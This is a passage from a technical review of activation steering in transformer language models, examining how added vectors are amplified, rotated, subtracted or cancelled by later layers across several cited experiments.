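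Part of that fall could be dilution. But the researchers also set the whole stream to zero at every image token, one layer at a time. This ruined the descriptions in early layers but barely changed their coherence after layer 12, because attention had by then copied most of the necessary information into the text tokens. A vector added to the image tokens after that can reach the last layer at full length with almost no effect on the answer. Layer 12 is only a rough boundary, since a fluent description of the wrong picture would still count as coherent. The last token of a prompt doesn't have this problem, because the unembedding reads its stream directly.

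### Does an earlier vector decay more?

It would be natural to expect so, because more blocks separate an early vector from the output. Random vectors give the cleanest test, since nobody has fitted them to a particular layer. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, added random unit vectors $\epsilon$ to the stream, scaled to 1 per cent of its length, and measured the change in the logits per unit of length added:

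$$\lambda(\ell) = \text{mean}_\epsilon\;\frac{\|f(h_\ell + a\epsilon) - f(h_\ell)\|}{a}, \qquad a = 0.01\,\|h_\ell\|.$$

Here $f$ is the part of the model from layer $\ell$ to the logits, and the mean is over ten random vectors. On arithmetic prompts in Gemma-2-2B, this gain fell steadily from 1,038 at layer 18 to 699 at layer 22 and 415 at layer 24, so within this range a random vector changed the output more when it was added at an earlier layer.

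If no later block responded to the added vector, $\lambda$ would be the same at every layer, because the skip connections would carry the same vector to the same final normalization. The higher values at earlier layers must therefore come from the blocks in between enlarging the effect. But $\lambda$ measures the effect per unit of the added vector's length. Multiplying it by the stream's length would give the effect per unit of the vector's size relative to the stream, and on that measure the fall between layers 18 and 24 would disappear if the stream grew by a factor of 2.5 between them.

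The gain jumps from 415 at layer 24 to 1,469 at layer 25, the last layer. If the layers count block outputs, only the final normalization and the unembedding come after layer 25, so 1,469 is the direct effect of a unit random vector. The lower gain at layer 24 would then mean that the last block cancels most of that effect. This is possible, and Jaca and colleagues saw disturbances shrink over the last layers of a different model. But Billa also found that Gemma's final layer gives anomalous readings on other measures, so the jump is weak evidence for cancellation.

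Difference-in-means vectors in the same study showed nearly the opposite pattern across layers. At each layer, Billa computed a new vector by subtracting the mean activation on prompts with other answers from the mean on prompts with the target answer, then measured how much the vector changed the target answer's probability. In Gemma-2-2B, a vector meant to turn London into Paris had no effect at layer 13 of 26, but at layer 22 it made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France". In OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, such a vector failed at layer 8 and worked at layer 13. Across Gemma's layers, the rank correlation between random gain and steering effect ranged from −0.73 to −0.99 for five kinds of task.

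Billa interprets high gain as a sign of an unstable representation, in which steering has unpredictable effects. Depth could also explain the correlation. Over the layers for which Billa lists random gain, it mostly falls with depth, while these vectors work better with depth, so gain and steering success would correlate even if neither affected the other. Billa controlled for depth when testing the paper's main predictor of steering success but reports no such control for gain.

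That predictor also suggests why the early vectors failed. It applies the unembedding directly to a layer's stream and counts how often the top token is the right answer. In Gemma-2-2B the count was zero for all five tasks up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. A vector computed at layer 13 therefore doesn't yet point towards the answer token, and the later blocks did not turn it into one that does. It seems to have failed because of how it was made rather than because of general decay, since random changes of a given length have more effect the earlier they enter, at least from layer 18 on. Some concepts can be steered well before the last layers. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, Billa found that a refusal direction did nothing useful at layers 0 to 2 but had strong effects from layer 8 on.

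Early injection hardly weakens the effect of vectors trained by gradient descent. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* trained one vector at a time at each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged the accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. The model scored 14.3 without steering, between 35 and 40 with a vector at any one of layers 0 to 22, and 29.4 with a vector at layer 27, the last. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 11.7 without steering, 14.7 with a vector at the last layer, and between 20.1 and 24.7 with a vector at any other layer. Training can find a direction that the later blocks respond to, so these scores show what is achievable from each layer, not how well a given vector would work there.

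### The dip at layers 23 and 24

The Qwen profile has one break, at layers 23 and 24, where trained vectors scored only 20.9 and 21.1, compared with 35.5 at layer 22 and 38.2 at layer 25. To find the cause, the researchers trained vectors at successive points between the layer 24 and layer 25 MLPs. A vector placed just after layer 25's input normalization recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. They concluded that this normalization limits the effect of vectors that pass through it.

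The experiment locates the problem well, but attenuation can't fully explain it. The skip connection also carries a vector added at the output of layer 24 past layer 25. If normalization had shrunk the vector to nothing, layer 25 would not have responded to it, and the stream after that layer would contain exactly the added vector, as if it had been injected there. A trained vector at that point scores 38.2. So the low score means either that layer 25 responds to the vector in a harmful way or that training failed to find a good vector that was available.

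The vectors from layers 0 to 22 pass through the same normalization and do well. But by layer 25, earlier blocks have added their own responses, so the shift that arrives there differs from the injected vector. The size of the dip also depends on how the model picks its tokens. When the model always took the most likely token, the scores at layers 23 and 24 rose to 31.4 and 33.4, compared with 24.8 without steering and 37.1 at layer 22. The Llama model has no such dip. So far the dip has appeared in only one model with one training method, which is too little evidence to conclude that late normalizations generally block steering vectors.

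### Scaling the coefficient to the layer

Because the stream's length differs so much between layers, many experimenters choose a relative strength $\rho$ and set the coefficient from it:

$$\alpha_\ell = \rho\,\frac{\overline{\|h_\ell\|}}{\|v\|}.$$

The bar denotes an average over ordinary tokens. A vector perpendicular to the stream then turns it by the same angle at any layer. By contrast, a fixed coefficient that works at layer 10 might be too weak to notice at layer 25, and one tuned for layer 25 might make the text incoherent at layer 10. One average per layer is usually enough if it excludes the first token, since the lengths of the other tokens' activations vary little within a layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, including the first token could make the coefficient several times too high.

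Differences in the vectors' own lengths are another reason to rescale. Billa's difference-in-means vectors in Gemma-2-2B ranged in length from 2.4 for one concept to 149 for another. Across 27 concepts, longer vectors tended to change predictions on unrelated prompts more (rank correlation 0.96). Comparing such vectors at their natural lengths therefore mostly compares their lengths.

Coefficients also do not carry over between architectures. Srivastava and Kanan's LayerRoPE replaces the separate gains with one shared gain that varies with depth according to a formula. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, it gave the stream 4 to 100 times the variance of the ordinary version. The stream's norm is therefore roughly 2 to 10 times larger, so the same added vector would be 2 to 10 times smaller relative to it.

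Scaling each vector in proportion to the activations at its injection layer makes the vectors' relative sizes equal only on entry. In the example above, two vectors that each entered at 20 per cent of the stream ended at 5 and 20 per cent, so this scaling favours late layers in comparisons at the output. Using a fixed length favours early layers, because early blocks receive the vector at a larger relative size. Trying a range of coefficients at every layer and comparing the layers at their best settings avoids choosing between the two methods.

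## How the shift changes direction from layer to layer

A shift can keep its length, and even its share of the residual stream, while turning away from the added vector. By the recursion, it turns whenever a block's output changes in a direction that isn't parallel to the shift. Attention heads and MLPs both turn the shift. A head can turn it the same way at every token, but how an MLP turns it depends on the token.

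### How an attention head turns the vector

In each attention head, the query and key matrices determine the attention weights. The value matrix compresses each token's normalized stream into a short vector. The output matrix expands the weighted sum of these vectors to full length, and the head adds the result to the stream. The value and output matrices act one after the other, so they combine into a single matrix $M$ that doesn't depend on the input.

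*Small Vectors, Big Effects* derives what this does to an added vector when normalization is ignored. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, include RMSNorm. If the same $\alpha v$ is present at every token, the head's output at token $i$ is

$$\sum_j a_{ij}c_j\,M(\gamma\odot h_j)\;+\;\alpha\Big(\sum_j a_{ij}c_j\Big)\,M(\gamma\odot v), \qquad c_j = \frac{\sqrt d}{\|h_j+\alpha v\|}.$$

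Here $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$. The first sum is the head's ordinary output, apart from changes in $a_{ij}$ and $c_j$. The second term is new, and it always points along $M(\gamma\odot v)$, which Cheng and colleagues call the steering value vector. The text can change only its length, because the attention weights and the factors $c_j$ are all positive. (Gemma 2 models normalize again after attention, which multiplies the steering value vector by a second fixed gain and rescales it.)

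Suppose the added vector is $(4, 0)$ and an attention head responds by adding $(0, 3)$ at one token. The shift becomes $(4, 3)$, a turn of 37 degrees. At a second token, where the residual streams that the head reads have twice the norm, the head adds only $(0, 1.5)$, so the shift turns by 21 degrees. Both shifts turn in the same direction, and the cosine similarity between them is 0.96.

The skip connections carry $\alpha v$ to every later layer, so each later head has a steering value vector that can be computed before running the model. If only one token is steered, only that token contributes a steering value vector. Each head then adds the same direction at every token that attends to the steered one, scaled by the attention weight.

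This term is only the direct effect of the added vector. The vector also changes the lengths of the residual streams, which rescales the head's ordinary output, and it can change the attention weights. Heads in later layers also receive what earlier blocks added in response to the vector, and that part does depend on the text.

### Why an MLP turns tokens differently

A gated MLP computes two numbers for each of its neurons, a gate $g$ and a content value $u$, from its normalized input $x$. It applies a nonlinear function $\phi$ to the gate, multiplies the result by the content value and sends the products through an output matrix $W_d$. For a small change $\delta$ in the normalized input, Adila and colleagues derive the change in output:

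$$\Delta y \approx W_d\big[\phi'(g)\odot u\odot(W_g\,\delta) + \phi(g)\odot(W_u\,\delta)\big], \qquad g = W_g x,\; u = W_u x.$$

Both terms depend on $g$, and the first also depends on $u$, so both vary with the token being processed. A neuron whose gate is shut has $\phi(g)$ and $\phi'(g)$ close to zero, so it hardly responds to $\delta$. The same shift therefore changes direction differently at two tokens with different active neurons. If this were the main effect, initially identical shifts would diverge as they passed through more blocks.

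### How far the shifts of different tokens spread apart

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, steering vectors trained with reinforcement learning gave similar accuracy at most layers, so the researchers tested whether an early vector turns into the vector that training finds at a later layer. In this persistence experiment, they added each vector in turn and recorded the shift at every later layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B (28 layers) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (32 layers).

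Their first measure is the agreement defined earlier, the average cosine between each token's shift and the mean shift. Some of the raw values are:

| Model | Vector added at layer | One layer on | Lowest value | After the last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0 | 0.96 | 0.31 (layer 25) | 0.57 |
| Qwen | 2 | 0.96 | 0.34 (layer 25) | 0.55 |
| Qwen | 5 | 0.88 | 0.32 (layer 25) | 0.62 |
| Llama | 0 | 0.84 | 0.24 (layer 11) | 0.57 |
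| Llama | 2 | 0.74 | 0.27 (layer 11) | 0.56 |
| Llama | 7 | 0.77 | 0.45 (layer 12) | 0.56 |

In Qwen, agreement was at least 0.80 one layer later for every vector. It then fell gradually, to a low of 0.29 for the vector from layer 1, and recovered near the output. In Llama, agreement fell faster, to as little as 0.74 after one layer, and began to recover in the middle of the network.

The cosine between two tokens' shifts is roughly the square of the agreement, if the parts outside the mean direction are unrelated. An agreement of 0.24 therefore corresponds to a cosine of about 0.06, and 0.57 to about 0.32. At layer 11 of Llama, the mean direction accounts for only about 6 per cent of the squared length of a typical shift from layer 0, so a fixed vector added at layer 11 could reproduce only that part.

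The spread depends on where the shift is in the network as well as on how many blocks it has crossed. In Llama, the vectors from layers 0 to 4 all reach their lowest agreement at layer 11, although the first has crossed eleven blocks by then and the last only seven. Agreement can also rise quickly. For the vector from layer 4, it goes from 0.31 at layer 12 to 0.43 at layer 13. Such a rise means the block made similar changes at many tokens. The value and output matrices can produce such changes, but the experiment didn't trace the rise to particular components.

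Every token's shift still contains the added vector $\alpha v$, which would keep agreement above zero even if the responses had nothing in common. If the responses were unrelated between tokens and at right angles to $v$, agreement would equal the length of $\alpha v$ divided by the length of the shift. An agreement of 0.24 would then mean that the shift had grown to about four times the length of the added vector. But the mean direction could also consist mostly of a response that the tokens share. Separating these cases would require the cosine between each shift and its added vector, which neither of the experiment's two measures gives.

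### Whether early vectors become later ones

The second measure is the cosine between each token's shift at a given layer and the vector trained at that layer. In Qwen, this cosine was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 one layer after the steering vector was added, and it then fell towards zero. For the vector from layer 7, it was 0.48 at layer 8, 0.17 at layer 14 and 0.03 at layer 25, before rising to 0.14 after the last block. In Llama, the cosine was lower from the start, between 0.17 and 0.29 after one layer for vectors from layers 0 to 16. For the earliest of these vectors, it was about zero by layer 28.

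An early vector therefore does not turn into the later trained vectors. But a low cosine with those vectors does not show that the shift itself turned much, because the reference vector also changes at every layer. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) examined steering directions built separately at each layer of models with 28 to 34 layers, and found that the direction for a given concept generally rotates with depth. Only one way of constructing the directions kept a cosine of about 0.4 to 0.5 across 14 to 16 layers. These directions are not induced shifts, and they were not produced by reinforcement learning. But if trained vectors rotate in the same way, a shift's cosine with them would fall even if the shift kept exactly the same direction.

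The spread between tokens also lowers the figure. When the tokens' shifts have equal length, their average cosine with a reference vector is the agreement multiplied by the cosine between the mean shift and that vector. In Qwen, the vector from layer 0 has a cosine of 0.08 with the vector trained at layer 14, and the agreement there is 0.43, so the mean shift must have a cosine of about 0.19 with the layer 14 vector. This is more than twice the reported figure but still low. Training may lower the cosine further, because two runs at the same layer might find different vectors. The cosine between the vectors from two such runs would show how high these values could reasonably be.

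Steering vectors with low cosine similarity can still produce the same behavior. In 2024, Jacob and Turner reported more than 800 orthogonal vectors that all made a model write code. To test for this in Qwen, the researchers trained more vectors at layers 14 and 15, each orthogonal to the previous ones. None performed as well as the first, and accuracy fell with each new vector. From this and the low cosines, they concluded that steering at different layers relies on different learned mechanisms.

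The conclusion is plausible, but the orthogonal vectors are an imperfect comparison because they are the same at every token, while a shift that began at layer 0 varies with the text by layer 14. It can therefore have effects at layer 14 that no fixed vector added there could have. The unsteered score was 14.3. The vector trained at layer 0 raised it to 35.1, and the one trained at layer 14 raised it to 40.0, so a shift nearly at right angles to the layer 14 vector still produced most of the improvement that the layer 14 vector did.

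### Convergence after the last block

The shifts become more alike again at the end of the network. The researchers averaged the final shift for each injection layer in Qwen and compared the averages. For vectors added at layers 0 to 26, every pair of averages had a cosine of at least 0.75. These averages formed two groups, layers 0 to 17 and layers 18 to 26. The vector trained at layer 27, the last layer, had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the others. Llama showed the same broad pattern.

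Two shifts can therefore point in different directions at one layer and similar directions at the output. At layer 14, the mean shift from layer 0 has a cosine of about 0.19 with the vector trained there, as estimated above. After the last block, the two mean shifts have a cosine of at least 0.75. Even a linear map can bring two vectors closer in direction if it stretches some directions much more than others. For example, the vectors $(3, 1)$ and $(-1, 2)$ have a cosine of −0.14. If a map multiplies the second coordinate by 10, they become $(3, 10)$ and $(-1, 20)$, with a cosine of 0.94.

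Averaging over tokens also makes the convergence look stronger than it is for single tokens. After the last block, the agreement between single-token shifts and their mean is 0.57 for the vector from layer 0 and 0.71 for the one from layer 14. If the parts of the shifts outside the mean directions were unrelated, a cosine of 0.75 between the two mean shifts would correspond to only about 0.3 between individual shifts.

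The convergence has at least two possible explanations. All the vectors were trained for the same reward, so later blocks may convert them into similar changes in the next token. Alternatively, the last blocks may push almost any disturbance towards a few directions. Following random vectors of the same length to the last layer would help distinguish these explanations, because random vectors weren't trained for that reward.

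No block processes the vector at layer 27, so its final shift is the original component alone. Every other vector's final shift also includes a response from later blocks. That response seems to matter for the layer 26 vector, which loses accuracy if it bypasses the last block.

### A shared direction in a model trained to report steering

Fonseca Rivera and Africa found a similar convergence with vectors that stand for different concepts. They fine-tuned seven models to report when a vector has been added to the stream and to name its concept. They followed the shift through one of these models, Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers numbered from 0. Each vector was the activation on a prompt about a concept minus the average activation on 152 neutral words. They added each vector at layer 28, on the last token of the prompt. After training on 500 concepts, the model reported 90.8 per cent of injections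 of new concepts and gave no false alarms.

The shared direction is the average shift at layer 41 over the training concepts. For 18 concepts that the model had not seen in training, the cosine between the shift and this direction rose steadily from about 0.2 at layer 28 to about 0.75 at layer 41. It varied little between concepts (the standard deviation was below 0.05). Some of the rise is built into the measure, because the shared direction comes from shifts at layer 41. But the new concepts were not used to define that direction, so the high final value shows that their shifts have something in common with those of the training concepts.

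The researchers also tried to predict the shift at layer 41 from the added vector $v$, fitting each rule on 140 concepts and testing it on 28 others. Predictions from the affine map $Av + b$ had an average cosine of 0.85 with the real shift, compared with 0.44 for plain scaling, $\beta v$. Because scaling doesn't change direction, 0.44 is also the average cosine between the added vector and the shift 13 layers later. That cosine corresponds to an angle of about 64 degrees and is far above chance in a residual stream with thousands of dimensions.

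How much of the vector the blocks had cancelled depends on the length of the shift as well as its cosine of 0.44 with $v$. If the shift had grown to 2.3 times its original length, the blocks would have made no net change along $v$. If it had kept its original length, they would have removed more than half of its projection on $v$.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa take the gap between 0.44 and 0.85 as evidence that the later layers rotate the steering vector. But much of the gap could come from a vector that the layers add to every shift, and the average cosines allow a rough check. The final shift has a cosine of 0.44 with the steering vector and 0.75 with the shared direction, and the cosine between those two is about 0.2. For a typical concept with these values, the best combination of the steering vector and the shared direction would have a cosine of about 0.81 with the actual shift. The full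 matrix $A$ improves on that only slightly. The shift changes direction either way, but adding the same vector for every concept is a simpler explanation than a separate rotation for each one.

In one reported control, a prediction that used only the offset $b$ scored 0.31. This is hard to reconcile with the cosine of 0.75 between new concepts and the average shift, because the average shift is the best constant prediction in the least-squares sense. The lower score would make sense if $b$ came from the full affine fit with $A$ removed, since that offset need not resemble the average shift.

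The affine fit also covers a narrow range of vectors. With thousands of dimensions, $A$ has millions of entries, and 140 examples constrain it only along the directions that the training vectors span. The score of 0.85 is therefore good evidence that the map works for new concept vectors built in the same way, but it provides little evidence about random or refusal vectors.

### Whether the predicted shift is enough

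The researchers then added the predicted shift directly at layer 41 and compared the detection probability with that of other interventions:

| Added vector | Where | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.348 |
| Concept vector | Layer 28 | 0.502 |
| Predicted shift | Layer 41 | 0.503 |
| Concept vector | Layer 41 | 0.326 |
| Random vector of matching length | Layer 41 | 0.309 |

The predicted shift reproduced the effect of ordinary steering almost exactly, while the concept vector had no such effect at layer 41. The effect to explain is the rise in probability from 0.348 without any vector to 0.502. The 0.348 is not a false alarm rate, since the model gave no false alarms. These results are strong evidence that the later layers' response, which the prediction includes, is needed to turn the vector into a report. They don't show whether the report also needs the original component,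 because the prediction includes whatever remains of that too.

For the concept of anger, the researchers multiplied the added vector and the predicted shift by the unembedding matrix. The added vector lowered the score for "Yes" by 1.7 and left "No" unchanged, while the predicted shift raised "Yes" by 95.8 and lowered "No" by 155.9. The shared direction therefore seems to be largely an instruction to answer yes, which would explain why all the concepts converge on it. The model also named the right concept in 78.2 per cent of cases, so information about the concept must survive too. That information could be in the part of the shift outside the shared direction, or in what later tokens read from the steered token at earlier layers.

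Attention causes much of the change in the shift's direction. The researchers froze attention's outputs at their unsteered values in progressively more layers after the injection. For anger, the detection probability fell from 0.723 to 0.535 with layers 29 and 30 frozen, and to 0.393 with layers 29 to 41 frozen. For love, it fell from 0.520 to 0.387 and then to 0.332, slightly below the unsteered level. For fear, it rose slightly at first and then fell to 0.393. When attention in layers 29 and 30 could respond but the shift could go no further, detection returned to the unsteered level. The change in direction therefore needs contributions from many layers. Freezing an attention output removes both the steering value vector and any change in the attention weights, so these results can't separate their effects.

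### What the fine-tuning limits

It is uncertain how much of this applies to ordinary models, because the fine-tuning changed the attention and MLP weights that process the shift and rewarded the model for giving the same kind of answer to hundreds of different vectors. It also damaged Gemma's other abilities. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 73.9 to 51.1 per cent, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 82.8 to 13.0 per cent.

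Results from the unmodified Gemma give some reason to expect that the shift also turns predictably in other models. For new concepts, the shifts predicted by an affine map fitted to that model had a cosine similarity of 0.79 with the real ones, compared with 0.83 for the fine-tuned model. But adding the shifts predicted for the unmodified model to the fine-tuned one did not trigger detection. Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that fine-tuning redirected a computation the model already had.

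The similar scores are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it, because two different networks could each be close to affine over a narrow set of concept vectors without sharing a mechanism. The finding that carries over best is that a simple map can predict how later layers transform concept vectors of this kind. The convergence on a "yes" direction, the injection results and the 64-degree turn all come from the fine-tuned model.

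## What reaches the logits, and whether the original vector is still needed

The blocks just after the injection layer might quickly convert a steering vector into another state that sustains itself. The original component could then disappear without weakening the steering effect. Alternatively, the original component might continue to contribute to the effect because blocks far from the injection layer still respond to it directly.

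Removing the original component partway through the network, while keeping the blocks' response to it, tests whether the vector is still necessary. Adding the vector close to the output, where few or no blocks can respond to it, tests whether it is sufficient there.

### Subtracting the vector later

Shih and colleagues ran the add-and-subtract test on function vectors, which each represent a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. To make one, they gave the model ten solved examples followed by a query, picked the attention heads whose outputs mattered most for the task, and averaged those outputs over 45 prompts. They then shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and added the vector at the last token to try to restore the right answer. In the settings they examined most closely, they added it at block 7 in Qwen2.5-7B (28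 blocks) and block 8 in Llama-3.1-8B (32 blocks).

The subtraction test used seven vectors per model, selected from eight built from four word tasks because they clearly outperformed comparison vectors. In all fourteen cases, the task-specific effect vanished unless the subtraction came late. The earliest block at which much of the effect survived subtraction ranged from 22 to 24 in Qwen and from 18 to 25 in Llama.

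This is good evidence against quick conversion. A vector added at block 7 of Qwen passes through about fifteen blocks before it can be subtracted without removing its effect. Subtracting it just after the injection layer adds little evidence, because that mostly undoes the injection before anything has responded. Subtractions in the middle of the network are more informative, because the effect still disappears even though many blocks have already responded.

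Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, added a persona vector at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned versions of these models. Projecting the vector out at layer 22 removed most of its effect on refusals, but projecting it out at layer 24 left half or more. The vector had crossed only four blocks by layer 24, so how much of the effect survives may depend on how close the removal is to the output, rather than on how many blocks have processed the vector.

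### Adding the vector only at the end

If the original component is needed for so long, one might expect it to act on the logits directly. Shih and colleagues tested this by adding the unchanged function vector only after the final block. A score of 1 would match the gain from copying in activations from a correct prompt:

| Where they added the vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Usual block | 0.544 | 0.824 |
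| After the final block | −0.032 | 0.057 |

Both final-block values are compatible with zero. The researchers warn that this supplementary comparison failed one of its numerical checks, and they don't use it to support their main conclusion. The check required the length of a different vector in the comparison to match the function vector's to within one part in 100,000, but rounding to 16-bit numbers left errors of about one part in 10,000. These errors seem unlikely to affect the final-block result, but it is still a secondary result from one task per model.

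A simple mechanism would produce both findings. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates and someone adds $(4, 0)$ at block 7. Block 20 responds to the first coordinate by writing $(0, 3)$, and the unembedding responds only to the second coordinate. Subtracting the vector at block 15, before block 20 can respond to it, removes the effect. Subtracting it at block 25 leaves $(0, 3)$, which has the full effect. Adding $(4, 0)$ after the last block changes no logit.

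The way Shih and colleagues made their vectors also suggests that the blocks responding to them come late. The main Qwen vector combines outputs from heads in layers 16 to 18, and the Llama vector comes from a head in layer 13 (assuming the head labels give the layer first, as is usual). When a model does the task normally, these outputs enter the stream at those layers, so whatever uses them must come afterwards. A copy added at block 7 or 8 would have to last until then.

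### Whether the subtraction itself does damage

By the middle of the network, many blocks have changed their outputs in response to the vector. Removing the vector there leaves a residual stream that contains those changes but not the vector, a combination that occurs in neither the steered nor the unsteered run. The steering effect might vanish because this combination disrupts later blocks, even if they no longer depended on the vector.

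The size of the vectors makes this a serious objection. The main Qwen vector had a length of about 211, while the natural difference between a correct and a shuffled prompt was typically below 3. If the blocks had cancelled even a tenth of the vector, the subtraction would overshoot by about 21.

On the other hand, the effect could vanish without any damage. Subtracting $\alpha v$ at block $m$ is the same as injecting $-\alpha v$ there. Let $E_k$ be the effect of adding the vector at block $k$ alone. If the effects simply added up, as they do for very small shifts, the amount left after a subtraction would be

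$$E_\ell - E_m.$$

Suppose that adding the vector at block 7 raises the log-probability margin of the right answer by 2.4, roughly the figure for the main Qwen vector, and that adding it at block 15 would do the same. Adding it at block 7 and subtracting it at block 15 would then leave none of the gain. If adding the vector after the last block has no effect, subtracting it there leaves the full 2.4. In this simplified case, finding that the effect survives a late subtraction is equivalent to finding that the vector has no effect when added after the last block.

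Vectors this large probably don't behave so simply. In the same supplementary comparison, the researchers removed the part of the vector with a first-order effect on the margin, and the remainder still scored 0.545 in Qwen and 0.796 in Llama, almost the same as the whole vector. The sum is a useful baseline but not a reliable prediction, and measuring $E_m$ at every block would show how far the results depart from it.

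The comparison vectors began to affect the answer at blocks 9 to 15 in Qwen and 8 to 10 in Llama. Shih and colleagues call these "similar depths" to where the task-specific effect survives, but the ranges are at least seven blocks apart in Qwen and eight in Llama. If the comparison vectors went through the same add-and-subtract procedure, the response to a large vector can change the answer on its own quite early, though not in a task-specific way. Such general effects can be large. In the main Qwen setting, three structured comparison vectors of equal length scored between 0.612 and 0.665, more than the function vector. The subtraction test therefore shows that the task-specific part of the effect continues to depend on the vector, but it may not show this for the rest.

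A better control for damage would add the function vector early and subtract a different vector of equal length later. If the steering effect survived that, disruption from a large late change couldn't explain why subtracting the function vector itself removes the effect.

### What a self-sustaining state would look like

Shih and colleagues also studied a case where an edit clearly changes the state a model computes from. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to track a puzzle by writing down its state after each move. One bit of that state depends on the order of the moves. At layer 12, they edited the activation at this bit's token to represent the opposite value, but left the visible token unchanged. The model then applied the next move to the edited state in 80 per cent of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91 per cent in the other. Random edits of the same rank had this effect in about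 2 per cent of cases.

The change also lasted. In the second version, when the model wrote its own text, it followed the edited state on about 86 per cent of items at each of the next three steps. But part of this persistence comes from the text itself, because the model writes down a state computed from the edited one, which it can later read back.

In the first version, most of the effect passed through one attention connection at layer 22, from the edited token to the position where the model produces the next state. Blocking that connection removed 94 per cent of the model's preference for the edited state over the original one. The edit therefore had to remain available at its token for ten layers, in its original form or a processed one. Subtracting it at layer 20 would presumably have destroyed the effect, even though the edit did change the model's state. So when a function vector's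 effect disappears after an early subtraction, this rules out quick conversion into another state, but the vector may still have been acting as a state itself.

Another experiment tested whether function vectors signal "the correct answer" in general. The researchers assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels and then swapped the assignment. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment in 93.3 per cent of pairs and Llama in 70.3 per cent. A vector that signals correctness should push the model towards whichever label is correct. In Qwen, the reported averages imply that steering moved the log-probability margin towards label 1 in both cases, by about 1.4 when label 0 was correct and about 0.8 when label 1 was correct. In Llama, steering had almost no effect when label 0 was correct and moved the margin towards label 0 by about 0.5 when label 1 was correct.

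So the vectors do not carry a general correctness signal. They could still carry a more specific one, since there is no obvious reason why a vector for translating into Spanish would favour an arbitrary label over a Spanish word.

### Skipping parts of the last block

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* reports different results for the original component near the output. The researchers trained a vector at the penultimate layer, from which it normally passes through one more block, then added it at later points in that block. When they add it after attention but before the MLP, only the MLP can respond to it within the block. When they add it after the whole block, only the final normalization and the unembedding act on it, so this is the same kind of test as the final-block injection of function vectors.

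Here the original component produced much of the effect by itself. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the penultimate vector raises mean accuracy by 22.6 points. Skipping the whole block leaves an effect comparable to that of the vector trained at the last layer, which gains 15.1 points. If the two effects are about equal, the original component alone keeps roughly two thirds of the gain. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same calculation gives a little over a third (3.0 of 8.4 points).

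According to the paper, skipping only attention kept over half of the gain in Qwen and about 70 per cent in Llama. The Qwen figure is puzzling because skipping the whole block, including the MLP that the paper identifies as the main contributor, already keeps about two thirds. The figure would make sense if the paper measured the gain from the level reached by skipping the whole block. Skipping attention would then keep more than 80 per cent of the total gain in Qwen and about 80 per cent in Llama.

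The rest of the gain came from attention. In Qwen, adding the vector to the input of a single head's value matrix recovered the rest, while adding it to any one head's queries or keys made little difference. In Llama, no single head was enough. But in both models, a new vector trained from scratch just before the MLP did about as well as the penultimate vector (19.9 against 20.1 in Llama). The penultimate vector therefore needs attention for its full effect, but the new vector can improve the model's mathematics about as much without it.

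The vector trained at the last layer shows how much a direct change to the logits can achieve. In Qwen, it mainly raises the probability that the answer begins with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt without steering raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, which the paper estimates is about three quarters of the vector's gain. Changing the logits for one token can therefore affect a whole solution, because the model writes everything else after it. When the penultimate vector passes through the last MLP, it also favours words about the process, such as "calculations" in place of "solution", and tokens that start a new line or a comment in Python code.

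### Why the vectors differ at the output

The function vectors had almost no effect when added after the last block, while the penultimate vector kept a third to two thirds of its gain. The concept vectors of Fonseca Rivera and Africa also had no effect when added directly at layer 41. The difference most likely comes from how the vectors were made. Only one block separated the penultimate vector from the unembedding during training, so training could find a direction that the unembedding responds to. The function vectors came from the outputs of heads well before the end of the network, and that procedure doesn't select for a direct effect on the logits.

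Some of the gap between near zero and two thirds could also come from differences in how the experiments steered and what they measured. Shih and colleagues steered one token and compared the probabilities of two answers. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* steered throughout generation and scored whole solutions, where a small push on an opening word can have a large effect.

Neither set of experiments shows which blocks still respond to the original component, because subtracting it from the stream removes it for every later block at once. Cheng and colleagues used a method that could test the blocks separately. They treated the model as a network of connections, each running from one component's output to a later component's input, and steered the model towards or away from refusing requests while holding selected connections at their unsteered values.

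About a tenth of the connections after the injection layer (900 of 8,790 in Gemma 2 2B, for example) were enough to recover 85 per cent of the effect on the logits. The remaining connections had almost no effect on their own. The most important connections led mainly into attention values, MLPs and the unembedding, with almost none into queries or keys. Holding all the attention weights at their unsteered values reduced steering performance by only 8.83 per cent across three models. Since the steered stream at the injection layer is one of the sources of these connections, blocking its connections to later components one at a time could show which components still depend on the original vector.

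## Later layers that recompute or cancel the change

Some components that read a steering vector may respond by adding output in the opposite direction. Researchers first studied this kind of response by removing signals rather than adding them. When they ablated a component, replacing its output with something uninformative, the model's prediction changed less than the component's own contribution implied, an effect called self-repair.

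### Self-repair after an ablation

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-type model, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact. They replaced the layer's output at the last token with its output on other prompts, then compared the layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer's output contributes to the logit of the model's top answer, calculated with the unembedding. The total effect is how much that logit changes when all later layers can respond to the ablation.

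In the examples studied, ablating one attention layer made a later one, layer 20, contribute more to the answer. Late MLPs also responded. Many normally lower the logit of the leading token, and they lowered it less when the attention layer promoting that token was ablated. For ablations in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Attention made up most of the response to early ablations, but for ablations at layer 23 of 32, nearly all of it came from the MLPs.

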